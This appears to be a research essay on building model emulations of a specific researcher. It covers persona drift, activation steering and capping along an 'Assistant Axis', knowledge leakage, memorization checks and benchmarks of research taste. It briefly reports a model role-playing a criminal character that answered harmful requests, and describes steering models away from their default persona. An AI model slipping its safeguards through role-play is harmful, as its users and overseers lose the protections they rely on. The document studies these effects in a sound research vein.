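The most direct solution is to update the anchor. Platnick and colleagues' design has an agent revise its own identity after each action, but they didn't test this step. If the emulation alone decides the revisions, the anchor will drift with it. The living original could decide them instead when she checks the day's notes, marking each affected view as kept, qualified or dropped. Between checks, the emulation could depart from a recorded view if it cites the result that justifies doing so. Her decisions would keep the anchor accurate,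 but the memo would become partly her own work.

### The Assistant Axis

Steering changes a model's internal activity. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat the activation as a point in space, look for directions that correspond to traits or characters, and push the activation along them.

*The Assistant Axis*, a study from January 2026, mapped characters in this way in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

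1. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to develop a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and to write five prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.
3. A judge model marked each answer as fully, partly or not in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not.
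4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, keeping fully and partly played versions of a role separate. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.
5. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

The leading direction had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. Roles were arranged along it similarly in all three models, with the default Assistant near the evaluators' extreme. The biggest difference between characters was therefore how much they resembled the Assistant. For their later experiments, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. The leading directions were nearly identical in Gemma's base model, so post-training probably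 didn't create them.

The researchers then simulated 100 conversations, of up to 15 turns each, on each of four subjects, and found the drift in therapy and philosophy mentioned earlier. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Models stayed near the Assistant when users made practical or technical requests, and moved away from it when users made emotional confessions, demanded that the model reflect on its own nature or asked for a particular authorial voice.

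In one example, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information and had answered the user's harmful requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its activity returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half the reruns. This change was welcome in a criminal character, but in an emulation of the decision theorist it would be persona drift, and a month of technical work would push the emulation toward it every day.

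### How activation capping works

Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far from the Assistant. If h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the chosen limit, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The software calculates h·v, which measures how far the activation lies towards the Assistant. If this is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is lower, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. For example, if h = (2, 5), v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, then h·v = 2, the minimum is −1, and the new activation is (3, 5). The second number, which might carry the subject of the conversation, stays the same.

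The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which was about the Assistant's average. They applied the rule to every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 harmful questions, each paired with a prompt that assigned a character likely to answer. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly fell, and some rose slightly. None of the models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

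Capping doesn't have to affect how a model processes its input. In a small experiment with Qwen, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applied capping only while the model was generating text, and the model's answers still stayed near the Assistant persona.

### Moving away from the Assistant without losing the person

Capping anchors a model to the Assistant, as does the reminder text that Ding and colleagues tested, but an emulated researcher has to be held away from the Assistant. The rule is easy to reverse, because replacing "min" with "max" turns its lower limit into an upper one. But limiting how much the model resembles the Assistant doesn't determine whom it resembles instead. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant, an economist it was playing claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The general role of "researcher"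 is also close to the Assistant, so pushing the decision theorist's emulation away could remove the methodical habits she shares with it.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, observed a similar loss when they steered a small Qwen model towards a typical human user while it imitated students who struggled with mathematics. When the prompt didn't describe the individual student, steering raised the similarity of the model's writing to the real student's from 2.10 to 2.33 on a five-point scale, but the similarity of its behavior stayed at 3.13. When the prompt described the individual's writing style, the strongest steering lowered overall similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. The strongly steered model also exaggerated the role, expressing doubt in 57% of its messages, compared with 39% for the unsteered model and 34% for real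 students.

Framing the prompt differently may help, even without steering. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that when they told a small Gemma model "You are" a teacher or a janitor, internal features associated with the Assistant remained active. When they asked it for a story, the features that bring out the Assistant were absent from the middle and later layers they studied. Having the model continue the decision theorist's notebook might therefore work better than telling it to be her, though nobody has compared the two for a real person.

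### What a direction for one researcher would require

The closest existing method is persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and steer traits such as flattery. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, followed this method for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They then subtracted the average activation under the second five from the average under the first five to get the behavior's direction.

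Steering worked well for personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 compared with 87.9 for ordinary prompting. For public figures such as Alan Turing and Marie Curie, it scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge that makes up an identity. A steering direction for the decision theorist should therefore supplement her writings in the prompt. *FleetPilot* (2026) combines the two for personalised text.

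Her colleagues could calculate the direction from her real passages, as methods described in *SteerX* (2025) do with a user's past responses. The choice of comparison text then matters a great deal. If they subtract the Assistant's answers to the same questions, and the differences simply add up, the result is

direction = (human − AI) + (academic prose − chat) + (decision theorist − generalist) + (her − other decision theorists)

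Only the last part is about her. Subtracting passages by several other decision theorists on the same questions would remove most of the rest. Averaging over 200 such pairs would also reduce random differences between passages by a factor of about 14 (√200).

Much of what remains could still be style, because her wording differs throughout a passage, while her judgment may show in only one sentence. Rewriting all the passages in the same plain prose before recording the activations would help. Style alone may also need more than one direction. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) found in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* that directions for aspects of an author's style, such as tone and structure, share a common part but otherwise conflict, so simple averaging partly cancels them.

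Her judgment is harder to reproduce. A fixed direction pushes every review the same way, so it might make the emulation as severe as she is in general, but it is much less suited to making the emulation defend the one proposal that everyone else dismisses. FleetPilot calculates a new direction for each request from the user's history, and *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) combines a general direction with others chosen for the context. Both depend on relevant past examples, which are scarce for an unseen problem.

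Her colleagues can test a direction before they steer with it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which personality directions were better at detecting traits than at producing them. Her colleagues could take 100 of her verdicts that weren't used to calculate the direction, on proposals where she disagreed with her field, and write each verdict and its opposite in the same neutral style. If the direction doesn't identify her verdicts more often than chance, it probably reflects her prose style or her field's views, and they shouldn't use it to steer the memo's conclusions.

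## Knowledge the person did not have

Even if the decision theorist's colleagues find a direction that reliably picks out her verdicts, the emulation will know things she doesn't. Its developers trained the underlying model on much of what people have published, while she has read decision theory, some philosophy and economics, and very little about neural networks.

Leakage occurs when an emulation uses knowledge the original did not have, or knowledge of later events that a test was meant to hide. Some of this knowledge comes from after the person's time or after the test's cutoff date. An emulation of Dennett would leak if it cited an AI system released after his death. An emulation built from the decision theorist's work up to 2023 would leak if the model had been trained on her 2025 paper. Other leaked knowledge was available in the person's time, but the person never acquired it. The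 decision theorist could have learned how statisticians correct for unreliable labels at any point in the last twenty years. She didn't, but her emulation knows it from the start.

Knowledge that came later is easier to study than expertise from other fields, because anyone can look up when a paper came out, but nobody has a list of everything one researcher knows. Most measurements therefore concern dates and apply to other fields only by analogy.

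### Why a model can't forget on request

Telling the model to ignore whatever the person didn't know can help it avoid stating such a fact when asked for it directly. The instruction helps much less when the fact influences the model's answer to a question about something else, because it adds to the context without changing the model's weights.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three large models, including GPT-4o, by telling them that their knowledge ended on an earlier date. When a question asked directly about something that had changed since then, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They switched only about 19.2% of the time when the answer depended on a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics would be held in 2020,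 because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021.

Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about half. But more reasoning doesn't always help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a selection of the same questions and found that asking it to think step by step lowered its success rate from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that it recalled later facts while reasoning. Its success rate was 66.4% when it first restated its cutoff in a short sentence and then briefly recalled relevant facts with their years.

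A rule against citing papers the decision theorist hasn't read would keep those papers out of the memo's references, but it might barely change which experiments the memo recommends.

### Papers that did not exist yet

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, ran a test closer to research. They gave models a topic in computer science and a date. One prompt told the model to assume that it was July 1, 2014, and to list the most notable deep learning papers of that year. They checked the answers as follows:

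1. Search the web for each title and discard papers that don't exist.
2. Look up the earliest date on which each remaining paper was available, using academic databases.
3. Count the paper as leaked if that date is on or after the cutoff.

Leakage rates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranged from 38.5% to 86.1%, depending on the model and prompt. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information didn't help. Its rate was 82.0% without the instruction and 86.1% with it. Having Claude and Gemini check their own lists and try again worked best, reducing their rates to about 40%.

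These numbers are less bad than they look. Liu and colleagues describe the rate both as a share of papers and as a share of answers containing any leak, but it is probably the share of answers, because the percentages match whole counts out of 77 to 96 answers. If each paper in a list of five has a 27.5% chance of being too late, 80% of lists will contain at least one such paper (1 − 0.725⁵ ≈ 0.80). The models may also have known a paper well without knowing the month it appeared, and all of the models date from 2024.

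In another test, the models had to forecast a share price one year ahead. GPT-4o's forecasts were suspiciously close to the real price 86.6% of the time, but only 7.2% of the time once it was told not to use later information. The same instruction also widened the average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts from about $72 to $491. Someone who didn't know the later price would have made an ordinary forecast, as the analysts did. Gemini came closer to that. Its share of suspiciously close forecasts fell from 36.2% to 5.9%, while its gap with the analysts grew only from $78 to $85.

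Liu and colleagues count an answer as valid only if it contains no leak and meets a separate quality standard, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by saying nothing useful.

### Testing what a character knows

Telling a model to answer as an AI from an earlier year is a simple kind of role-play. Asai and colleagues tested how well Llama 3.3 70B could do this, using 900 historical events from the 13th to the 21st century. They included only events the model could date correctly, so that it couldn't answer correctly in the role just because it didn't know about the event. They then set the cutoff zero to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The correct answer in the role was always no, which the model gave 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% with the two short recall steps.

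But a model that denied everything would score 100% on this test. An emulated researcher can also fail by knowing too little, so a test for the decision theorist would need several kinds of question.

| Question for the emulation | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Explain a training method she has never heard of | It gives an expert's explanation |
| Choose between two experiments, where only someone who knows that method would see the flaw in one | It avoids the flawed experiment more often than she does |
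| Explain a theorem from her own book | It pretends not to know |

The living original can provide the answers by taking the test herself before she reads about weak teachers. The most useful question is which experiment to choose, because an emulation can easily learn to deny knowing a term.

### Models trained only on old text

Never training the model on later knowledge is a surer way to keep it out. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of models for every year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by that year. They had just 7 billion tokens for the 1999 pair, which they reused several times. In tests of language understanding, these models matched or beat BERT (2018) and a GPT-2 model of similar size (2019). They also predicted share returns from the previous day's news about as well as Llama 3.1, a much larger model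 with no such restriction, so leakage of later knowledge seems to have made little difference in that test.

Later projects have made dated models easier to use. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes versions that follow instructions, including one trained only on text from 1999 or earlier, and reports that this restriction makes them weaker than current models. *DatedGPT* (2026) adds another series, similar in scale to ordinary models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Models of this size are far too small to write a useful research memo. Dated models are also laborious to produce. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that each new cutoff requires careful selection of texts and another round of training.

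A larger example is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To measure the effect of this restriction, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a second model on modern web text with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. Scanning errors probably explain some of the remaining difference. In controlled experiments, models trained on machine-read old pages performed 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning of the machine-read text raised this to 70%.

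Some later knowledge still got into talkie. Old books can have modern introductions and files can be misdated, so talkie learned a little about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after this training.

The equivalent for knowledge of other fields would be a model trained only on what the decision theorist has read. If she has read for three hours a day for 40 years, at 250 words a minute, she has read about 660 million words, or roughly 900 million tokens. That is about an eighth of the text used to train the 1999 models and less than 1/250 of the text used to train talkie. Language models need far more text than people do to learn, so a model trained on her reading alone would imitate her very poorly.

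### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known experiment with a dated model. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI only on what was known up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would consider it artificial general intelligence.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a small-scale attempt at something similar by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea. But it mostly failed, and seemed to imitate the language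 of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped Einstein reach general relativity. This was a large hint, since nobody in 1900 knew that thinking about lifts would help. The decision theorist's colleagues could make the same mistake if they have since read about a flaw in a method and ask the emulation for "the hidden flaw" in it.

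Hassabis's test measures capability rather than fidelity. Einstein spent more than two years working with field equations that turned out to be wrong, so an emulation of him as he was in 1911 would be a poor likeness if it went straight to the right equations, even though doing so would take excellent physics.

### When the person would have looked it up

Extra knowledge isn't always a problem. The colleagues want the memo the decision theorist would write after a month with the main papers and two critics, so the emulation should know what those papers contain. For anything outside the reading list, they have to ask whether she would have learned it during the month and what she would have done with it.

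Suppose the memo has to compare two ways of cleaning up a weak teacher's labels. Filtering removes the labels the teacher was least confident about, and voting combines the labels of three weak teachers. The emulation recommends voting, arguing that a model that knows the filtering rule could exploit it, which is the kind of reason the decision theorist usually gives.

The emulation had to know how to measure a teacher's confidence, but the main papers explain that, so the original researcher would have known it. The emulation may also know that models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for voting. She probably didn't know this at the start, but one of her critics would have told her. The emulation can fairly use this fact as long as it gives it the same weight she would. She might decide that shared mistakes are less dangerous than a rule an opponent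 can exploit, while another researcher would switch to filtering.

But suppose the model has also read that filtering failed in a large experiment published after the month ended. It may choose voting because of that result, then give her usual objection as the reason. The recommendation is correct and the argument sounds like hers, but her judgment had nothing to do with the choice, and she might well have wanted to try filtering for a week.

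Her colleagues can test for this by renaming filtering and changing its details so that the published failure no longer applies, while keeping the weakness that her objection is about. If the objection explains the recommendation, the emulation should still prefer voting. If it now prefers filtering, its original choice had another cause. One reversal could be chance, so they should repeat the test with perhaps twenty proposals and check with the living original that her objection applies to both versions of each.

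Knowledge of another field can also keep the emulation from asking useful questions. In her first week, the decision theorist might ask why anyone assumes that a weak teacher's mistakes are random. The emulation has already learned how machine learning researchers usually answer this, so it may never ask, and its memo will then include an assumption she would have challenged. Before giving the emulation anything to read, her colleagues can have it list what she would find strange about the problem. But models are bad at ignoring what they have learned, so it would be better to get the list from her, which should take her less than an hour.

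### Has the model read the test paper?

When a test hides a researcher's later work, the emulation shouldn't have access to that work, even if the researcher would have read up on the subject. If the decision theorist's colleagues build an emulation from her work up to 2023 and test it on her 2025 paper, a model trained on the paper can do well from memory. Comparing the paper's date with the model's training cutoff is a good start, but those dates are often approximate, and drafts may circulate before publication.

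A dispute in 2026 showed how a check for memorization can go wrong. A team took four recent papers on AI safety, hid every experiment except the main one, and had seven models propose up to 64 follow-up experiments. To check whether the models remembered the papers, the team asked them if they recognised the shortened versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that they recognised one paper and recalled its hidden experiments, so the team excluded those two models' results for that paper.

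A critic pointed out that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 could not have remembered the paper. Haiku 4.5 had come out in October 2025, two months before the paper, and Sonnet 4.6's knowledge ended in May 2025. It was also odd that these weaker models would remember a paper that a stronger one didn't. They had probably hallucinated their memories of it.

The team then gave the models only a paper's title and asked for its authors' surnames. None of the models named any of the disputed paper's six authors. Three models named four of another paper's five authors, but those four had also written a well-known earlier paper on a closely related subject, so this isn't clear evidence of memorization. The models missed the fifth author, who had not worked on the earlier paper. The few other correct guesses were the common surnames Li and Wang.

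To check whether a model had memorized a paper, the critic suggested giving it the title and authors, asking for every detail it remembers, and comparing its answer with that of a model trained before the paper existed. The older model's answer shows how much can be guessed, and real memories tend to include details that would be hard to guess. When the critic asked Claude Fable 5 about one of the critic's earlier papers, its answer included the detail that the model in the study added type hints (labels in computer code) during tests but not in real use. Both sides agreed that memorization had probably not affected the team's results.

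To apply this to the 2025 paper, the decision theorist's colleagues could list 20 arbitrary details, such as the names in its examples and the numbers in its payoff tables. If the emulation's underlying model gets five right and an older model gets four, there is little sign of memorization. If the underlying model gets 13 right and the older one gets four, the colleagues shouldn't use the paper to test the underlying model.

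A low score doesn't prove that the model hasn't read the paper. In the Olympics example, a later event affected answers to questions that never mentioned it. Similarly, a model that can't recall the paper's details might still lean towards its conclusions. If the original researcher is alive, she can offer safer test material, such as drafts she has never shared or typed into an AI system.

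## Sounding like the researcher and judging like the researcher

Even with drafts that no model has read, the decision theorist's colleagues could misjudge her emulation, because they will first notice whether it sounds like her. Her style consists of her word choice, tone, and favourite examples, such as the predictor who guesses an agent's move. She uses her research judgment to decide which problem to take up, which method to try, which result to distrust, and when to stop. An emulation can have one without the other. The Dennett model seems to have captured his content better than his style, and training can bring a model's wording closer to a researcher's while lowering its scores for judgment.

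Readers easily mistake style for judgment because they see so much more of it. A ten-page memo might have 300 sentences, each of which sounds like the researcher or doesn't, but only five real decisions. Suppose each decision is between two options and the emulation matches the researcher's choice 70% of the time. It would take about 25 decisions, or five memos, for that rate to be two standard errors above guessing.

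Good judgment also takes time to show. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites earlier work in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than people's, an advantage that disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. The emulated researcher's colleagues can measure fidelity sooner, since they only need to know what she would have decided. But a memo in her voice benefits from her record straight away, before anyone has checked the judgment in it.

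### Benchmarks that separate style from content

The next-paper test in *MirrorMind* is half of a benchmark called Sci-Twin, which has sixteen questions about each of 200 scientists. Eight are about facts, such as whether the scientist has worked on a given concept. The other eight, which *MirrorMind* calls style questions, involve picking the scientist's next paper from ten options.

Despite the name, these questions contain almost none of a scientist's style, because a language model wrote the summaries of all ten papers. They come closer to testing judgment, since a scientist's next paper reflects a choice of problem. But someone who has written three papers on coral reefs will probably write a fourth, and a model can pick it out by matching subjects. Two models without any memory system answered 37% and 42% of these questions correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Adding MirrorMind's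 record of the scientist raised these scores to 49% and 52%. The models therefore achieved roughly 70% or more of the improvement over guessing without that record.

*MirrorMind* presents the result as a step towards reproducing how a scientist thinks, but a choice among ten summaries is limited evidence for that. A finished paper rarely shows which results its author distrusted or which ideas they gave up on. If it has several authors, someone else may have chosen the problem.

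Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, divide the imitation of a person into six abilities: keeping to the person's opinions, remembering facts about them, reasoning as they do, and matching their vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. The first three concern content. The people imitated are users of a Chinese microblog and of the messaging service Telegram, along with characters from eight novels. In one task, a model picks the person's real reply out of four. Claude Sonnet 4 got 76% right on average and GPT-5 got 71%. In another, the model writes its own reply, and a judge model picks the reply most like the person's from a set that includes the model's reply and three wrong ones. The judge chose Claude Sonnet 4's reply only 48% of the time and GPT-5's only 49%.

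The models did best on vocabulary and opinions, and worst on tone and memory. Each pair includes one ability related to content and one related to expression, so the results don't show that models imitate style better than substance. (The paper's abstract lists sentence structure as a weak point instead of tone, and its conclusion lists unstable opinions.) On 50 of the microblog questions, GPT-5 scored 60% and three human annotators averaged 64%, a difference of two questions.

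The six scores also overlap more than they appear to. Annotators labelled each question with the main ability it tests, but a model can pick the right reply to a question about opinions by recognising how the person writes. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) separates style from content more clearly by using a judge model that scores how a reply is written separately from what kind of reply it is. The judge is also instructed not to reward polished prose unless the person writes that way. None of this work involves research, where the content is much harder to get right than in a Telegram reply.

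### How well models judge research at all

An emulation of the decision theorist needs, among other things, a general sense of which research is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models for this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The estimated accuracy of other researchers is 77%. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

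Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in the same format, so differences in style could reveal little. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart.

A score of 60% is only narrowly above chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error for random guessing is about 5 points, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Other results are better evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. It also got 69% right when the two proposals answered different research questions and it could see the questions. When both answered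 the same question, it got only 31% right, apparently because it rewarded the proposal that answered the question better. Like the researchers, it had been told to ignore how well the proposals answered the question.

Part of the test comes close to emulation, because the standard prompt tells the model to predict one researcher's taste, "not your own." When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Fable 5 still scored 60%, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. This isn't surprising, since the standard prompt contains nothing the researcher wrote. Adding researchers' earlier scores and comments raised Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%.

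With these examples, the models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked. One explanation was that one researcher marked down ideas that used a lot of synthetic data. That may be true, but knowing it is close to knowing someone's favourite examples. The rule doesn't explain why the researcher distrusts synthetic data, so a model can't use it to predict when they would make an exception.

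Individual taste could show only in the pairs where other researchers mostly disagreed with the researcher whose preference counted as correct. There were 16 such pairs, and Fable 5 got nine right.

### Were the researchers any better?

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about chance. Afterwards, agreement was clearly better than chance only where they reported strong confidence, at 68%. When the benchmark came out, a critic objected that the models hadn't been able to discuss anything, so the results didn't show that models judge worse than people.

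One of the benchmark's creators answered that the agreement is with researchers who took no part in the discussion. They added that a capable reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time better than a script that makes it imitate two people talking. But they accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

The data support only that narrower conclusion. Discussion did more than average two opinions, because averaging the partners' original scores left agreement at 57%. Some of the benefit probably came from catching mistakes, since 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another reader calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The decision theorist's quick verdicts may therefore be a poor target, and her colleagues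 should let her talk a proposal over with someone before they record what she thinks of it.

### Newer models and other measures

Nobody seems to have published TASTE scores for models released after July 2026. The closest substitute is Kanke's test from October, which includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read recent papers on language technology, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them before another model ran them all. In 38% of cases, the top-ranked experiment was the one that three judge models valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Kanke had no human rankings to compare with, so the test can't show how far these models' judgment is from that of researchers.

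In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), which covers papers from six disciplines, the older Fable 5 got an E without tools and a D with them.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest sign that good writing can hide weak judgment. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals by language models and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers for presentation, 75 to 62.5, but lower for expected success, 62 to 71. The gap in expected success may be exaggerated, because failed projects seldom become papers.

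Another way to measure taste is to use citations instead of expert opinion. A 2025 project took 38 papers on training language models to reason and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. It gave models descriptions of the methods, without the results, and had them choose one paper from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly with every prompt.

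This measure needs no raters, so it avoids the problem of raters disagreeing. But citations also depend on how famous the authors are and when the paper came out, and a researcher might predict them no better than the models did. Citations are also the wrong target for an emulation because they combine the choices of a whole field. A model that predicted them perfectly would have learned the field's taste without learning anything about the decision theorist's.

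### Taking the style out of the test

The simplest control is to rewrite all the texts in the same neutral prose before anyone compares them. A separate model would rewrite the decision theorist's own notes, the emulation's memo, and a memo that the emulation's underlying model wrote without her writings. Readers would then have to compare the texts by content alone.

Zhong and colleagues similarly checked whether models' proposals contained the same ideas as the 2026 papers. They reduced each document to a summary with fixed headings, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Models shared problems and motivations with the papers much more often than approaches or plans. This is partly because approaches are more specific, and the human papers also matched each other less often on them. But overall, the models' proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18%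 as well as the papers matched each other. An emulation could likewise agree with the decision theorist about what matters in training with weak teachers, then choose an experiment she would never run, and her colleagues might not notice because the prose sounds like hers.

Baig and colleagues tried a small version of this control in a real competition. In December 2025, they entered two proposals by a language model in the selection round for a research fellowship, after formatting them as usual and lightly editing the wording. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. The researchers had picked these two from 40, so the better one partly reflected human judgment.

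Neutral rewriting can leave clues to the researcher's identity. A reader who finds a predictor and a payoff table will know whose memo it is supposed to be. Rewriting can also remove the judgment, for example by turning an unusual objection into the standard one. Someone should therefore list the decisions and reasons in each text before and after rewriting, and check that the lists match.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) uses the opposite control. A model receives samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by that author, then has to write the text as the author would. The summary fixes the content, so comparing the result with the real text tests style. Using both controls would give the emulation separate scores for how it writes and what it decides.

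A stricter control is to combine her style with another person's decisions. That person should resemble her as closely as possible, or readers will tell the two apart by subject matter alone. *MUSES* (2026) offers a way to choose. To test whether other researchers' publication histories can stand in for a researcher's own, it picks people whose papers are most similar in content to the researcher's, with about as many publications and no papers in common.

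Suppose the decision theorist and a close colleague have reached opposite verdicts on 100 proposals. A writer prepares four versions of each review, and people who know the theorist's work see one version and say whether it expresses her judgment.

| Wording | Verdict and reasons | Readers who accept it as her judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hers | Hers | 90% |
| Hers | Her colleague's | 80% |
| Neutral | Hers | 55% |
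| Neutral | Her colleague's | 45% |

On average, her wording raises acceptance by 35 points, from 50% to 85%, while her actual judgment raises it by only 10, from 62.5% to 72.5%. These readers would accept someone else's opinion in her voice four times out of five, so their approval of an emulation would be nearly worthless as evidence about its judgment. Other readers might do much better, so it makes sense to test how well readers recognize her judgment before asking them to evaluate the emulation.

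Scoring the emulation's choices avoids the problem, because nobody has to read its prose. The emulation gives a yes or no on each of the 100 proposals, and her colleagues count how often it agrees with her. They should choose proposals so that she said yes to half of them and sided with the majority of her field on half. An emulation that always says yes, or always follows the majority, will then match her on exactly 50. A score of 65 would be three standard errors above 50, while 58 could easily be luck.

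The emulation can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. To check its reasoning, the researcher's colleagues can also show it four objections to the same proposal, all written in the same plain prose, and ask which one she raised. They can use the same multiple-choice format to ask which of several results she distrusted, or at what point she stopped working on a failing project.

### When the manner of arguing is part of the judgment

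A philosopher might reply that nobody can separate a researcher's style from their judgment so neatly. A rewriting model that put the phrase "phenomenal consciousness" into Dennett's answer would erase his objection to the phrase, which was part of his position. A thought experiment is partly a claim about which cases matter, and even the word "probably" can express a judgment about how strong an argument is.

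These are good reasons to rewrite philosophy carefully, but not every feature of a philosopher's prose is part of the judgment. One test is to replace the feature with a plain equivalent, then check whether the argument still supports the same conclusion and faces the same objections. Dennett's "digital boxes of truths" could become "systems that store true statements" without much loss. His remark that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is to "have a baby" is harder to replace. It is a joke, but it may also imply that a believer needs a body and an upbringing, and cutting the joke would remove that implication.

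The decision theorist's favourite example can be a matter of style or part of her reasoning. If her objection to a training method still works after someone replaces the predictor with a weather forecaster, the predictor was only style. The predictor has to stay if the objection depends on it reacting to its prediction of what the agent will do.

Her colleagues can also test whether the emulation shares her sense of what counts as a good argument. They could write two arguments for the same conclusion in equally plain prose, one from a general principle and one from a counterexample, and ask both her and the emulation which is more convincing. With enough such pairs, they could see whether the two judge arguments alike, even if the emulation's writing never sounds like hers.

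## Blind review by the living original

The decision theorist can also judge the emulation's answers, as long as she doesn't know which ones they are. On an unseen problem, this may be the most direct test of fidelity, because nobody else can say with authority what she would have thought. No published study seems to have done this. In the closest cases, either other people judged the answers or the original knew which ones came from the model.

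### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the full design and results of the test with Daniel Dennett. Dennett first wrote answers of 40 to 122 words to ten questions about themes in his work, such as consciousness, free will and God. The researchers then put the same questions to a version of GPT-3 they had fine-tuned on his writings, and collected four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, and two others for different reasons, but never chose answers for their quality. They also standardised the punctuation and cut the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's.

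The judges saw all five answers to a question and guessed which one was Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly).

| Judges | Correct guesses | Average rating of Dennett's answers | Average rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts on Dennett | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
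| 302 readers of a philosophy blog | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 ordinary participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of Dennett, so they tried to pick the answer written by a real philosopher. They did not do significantly better than chance.

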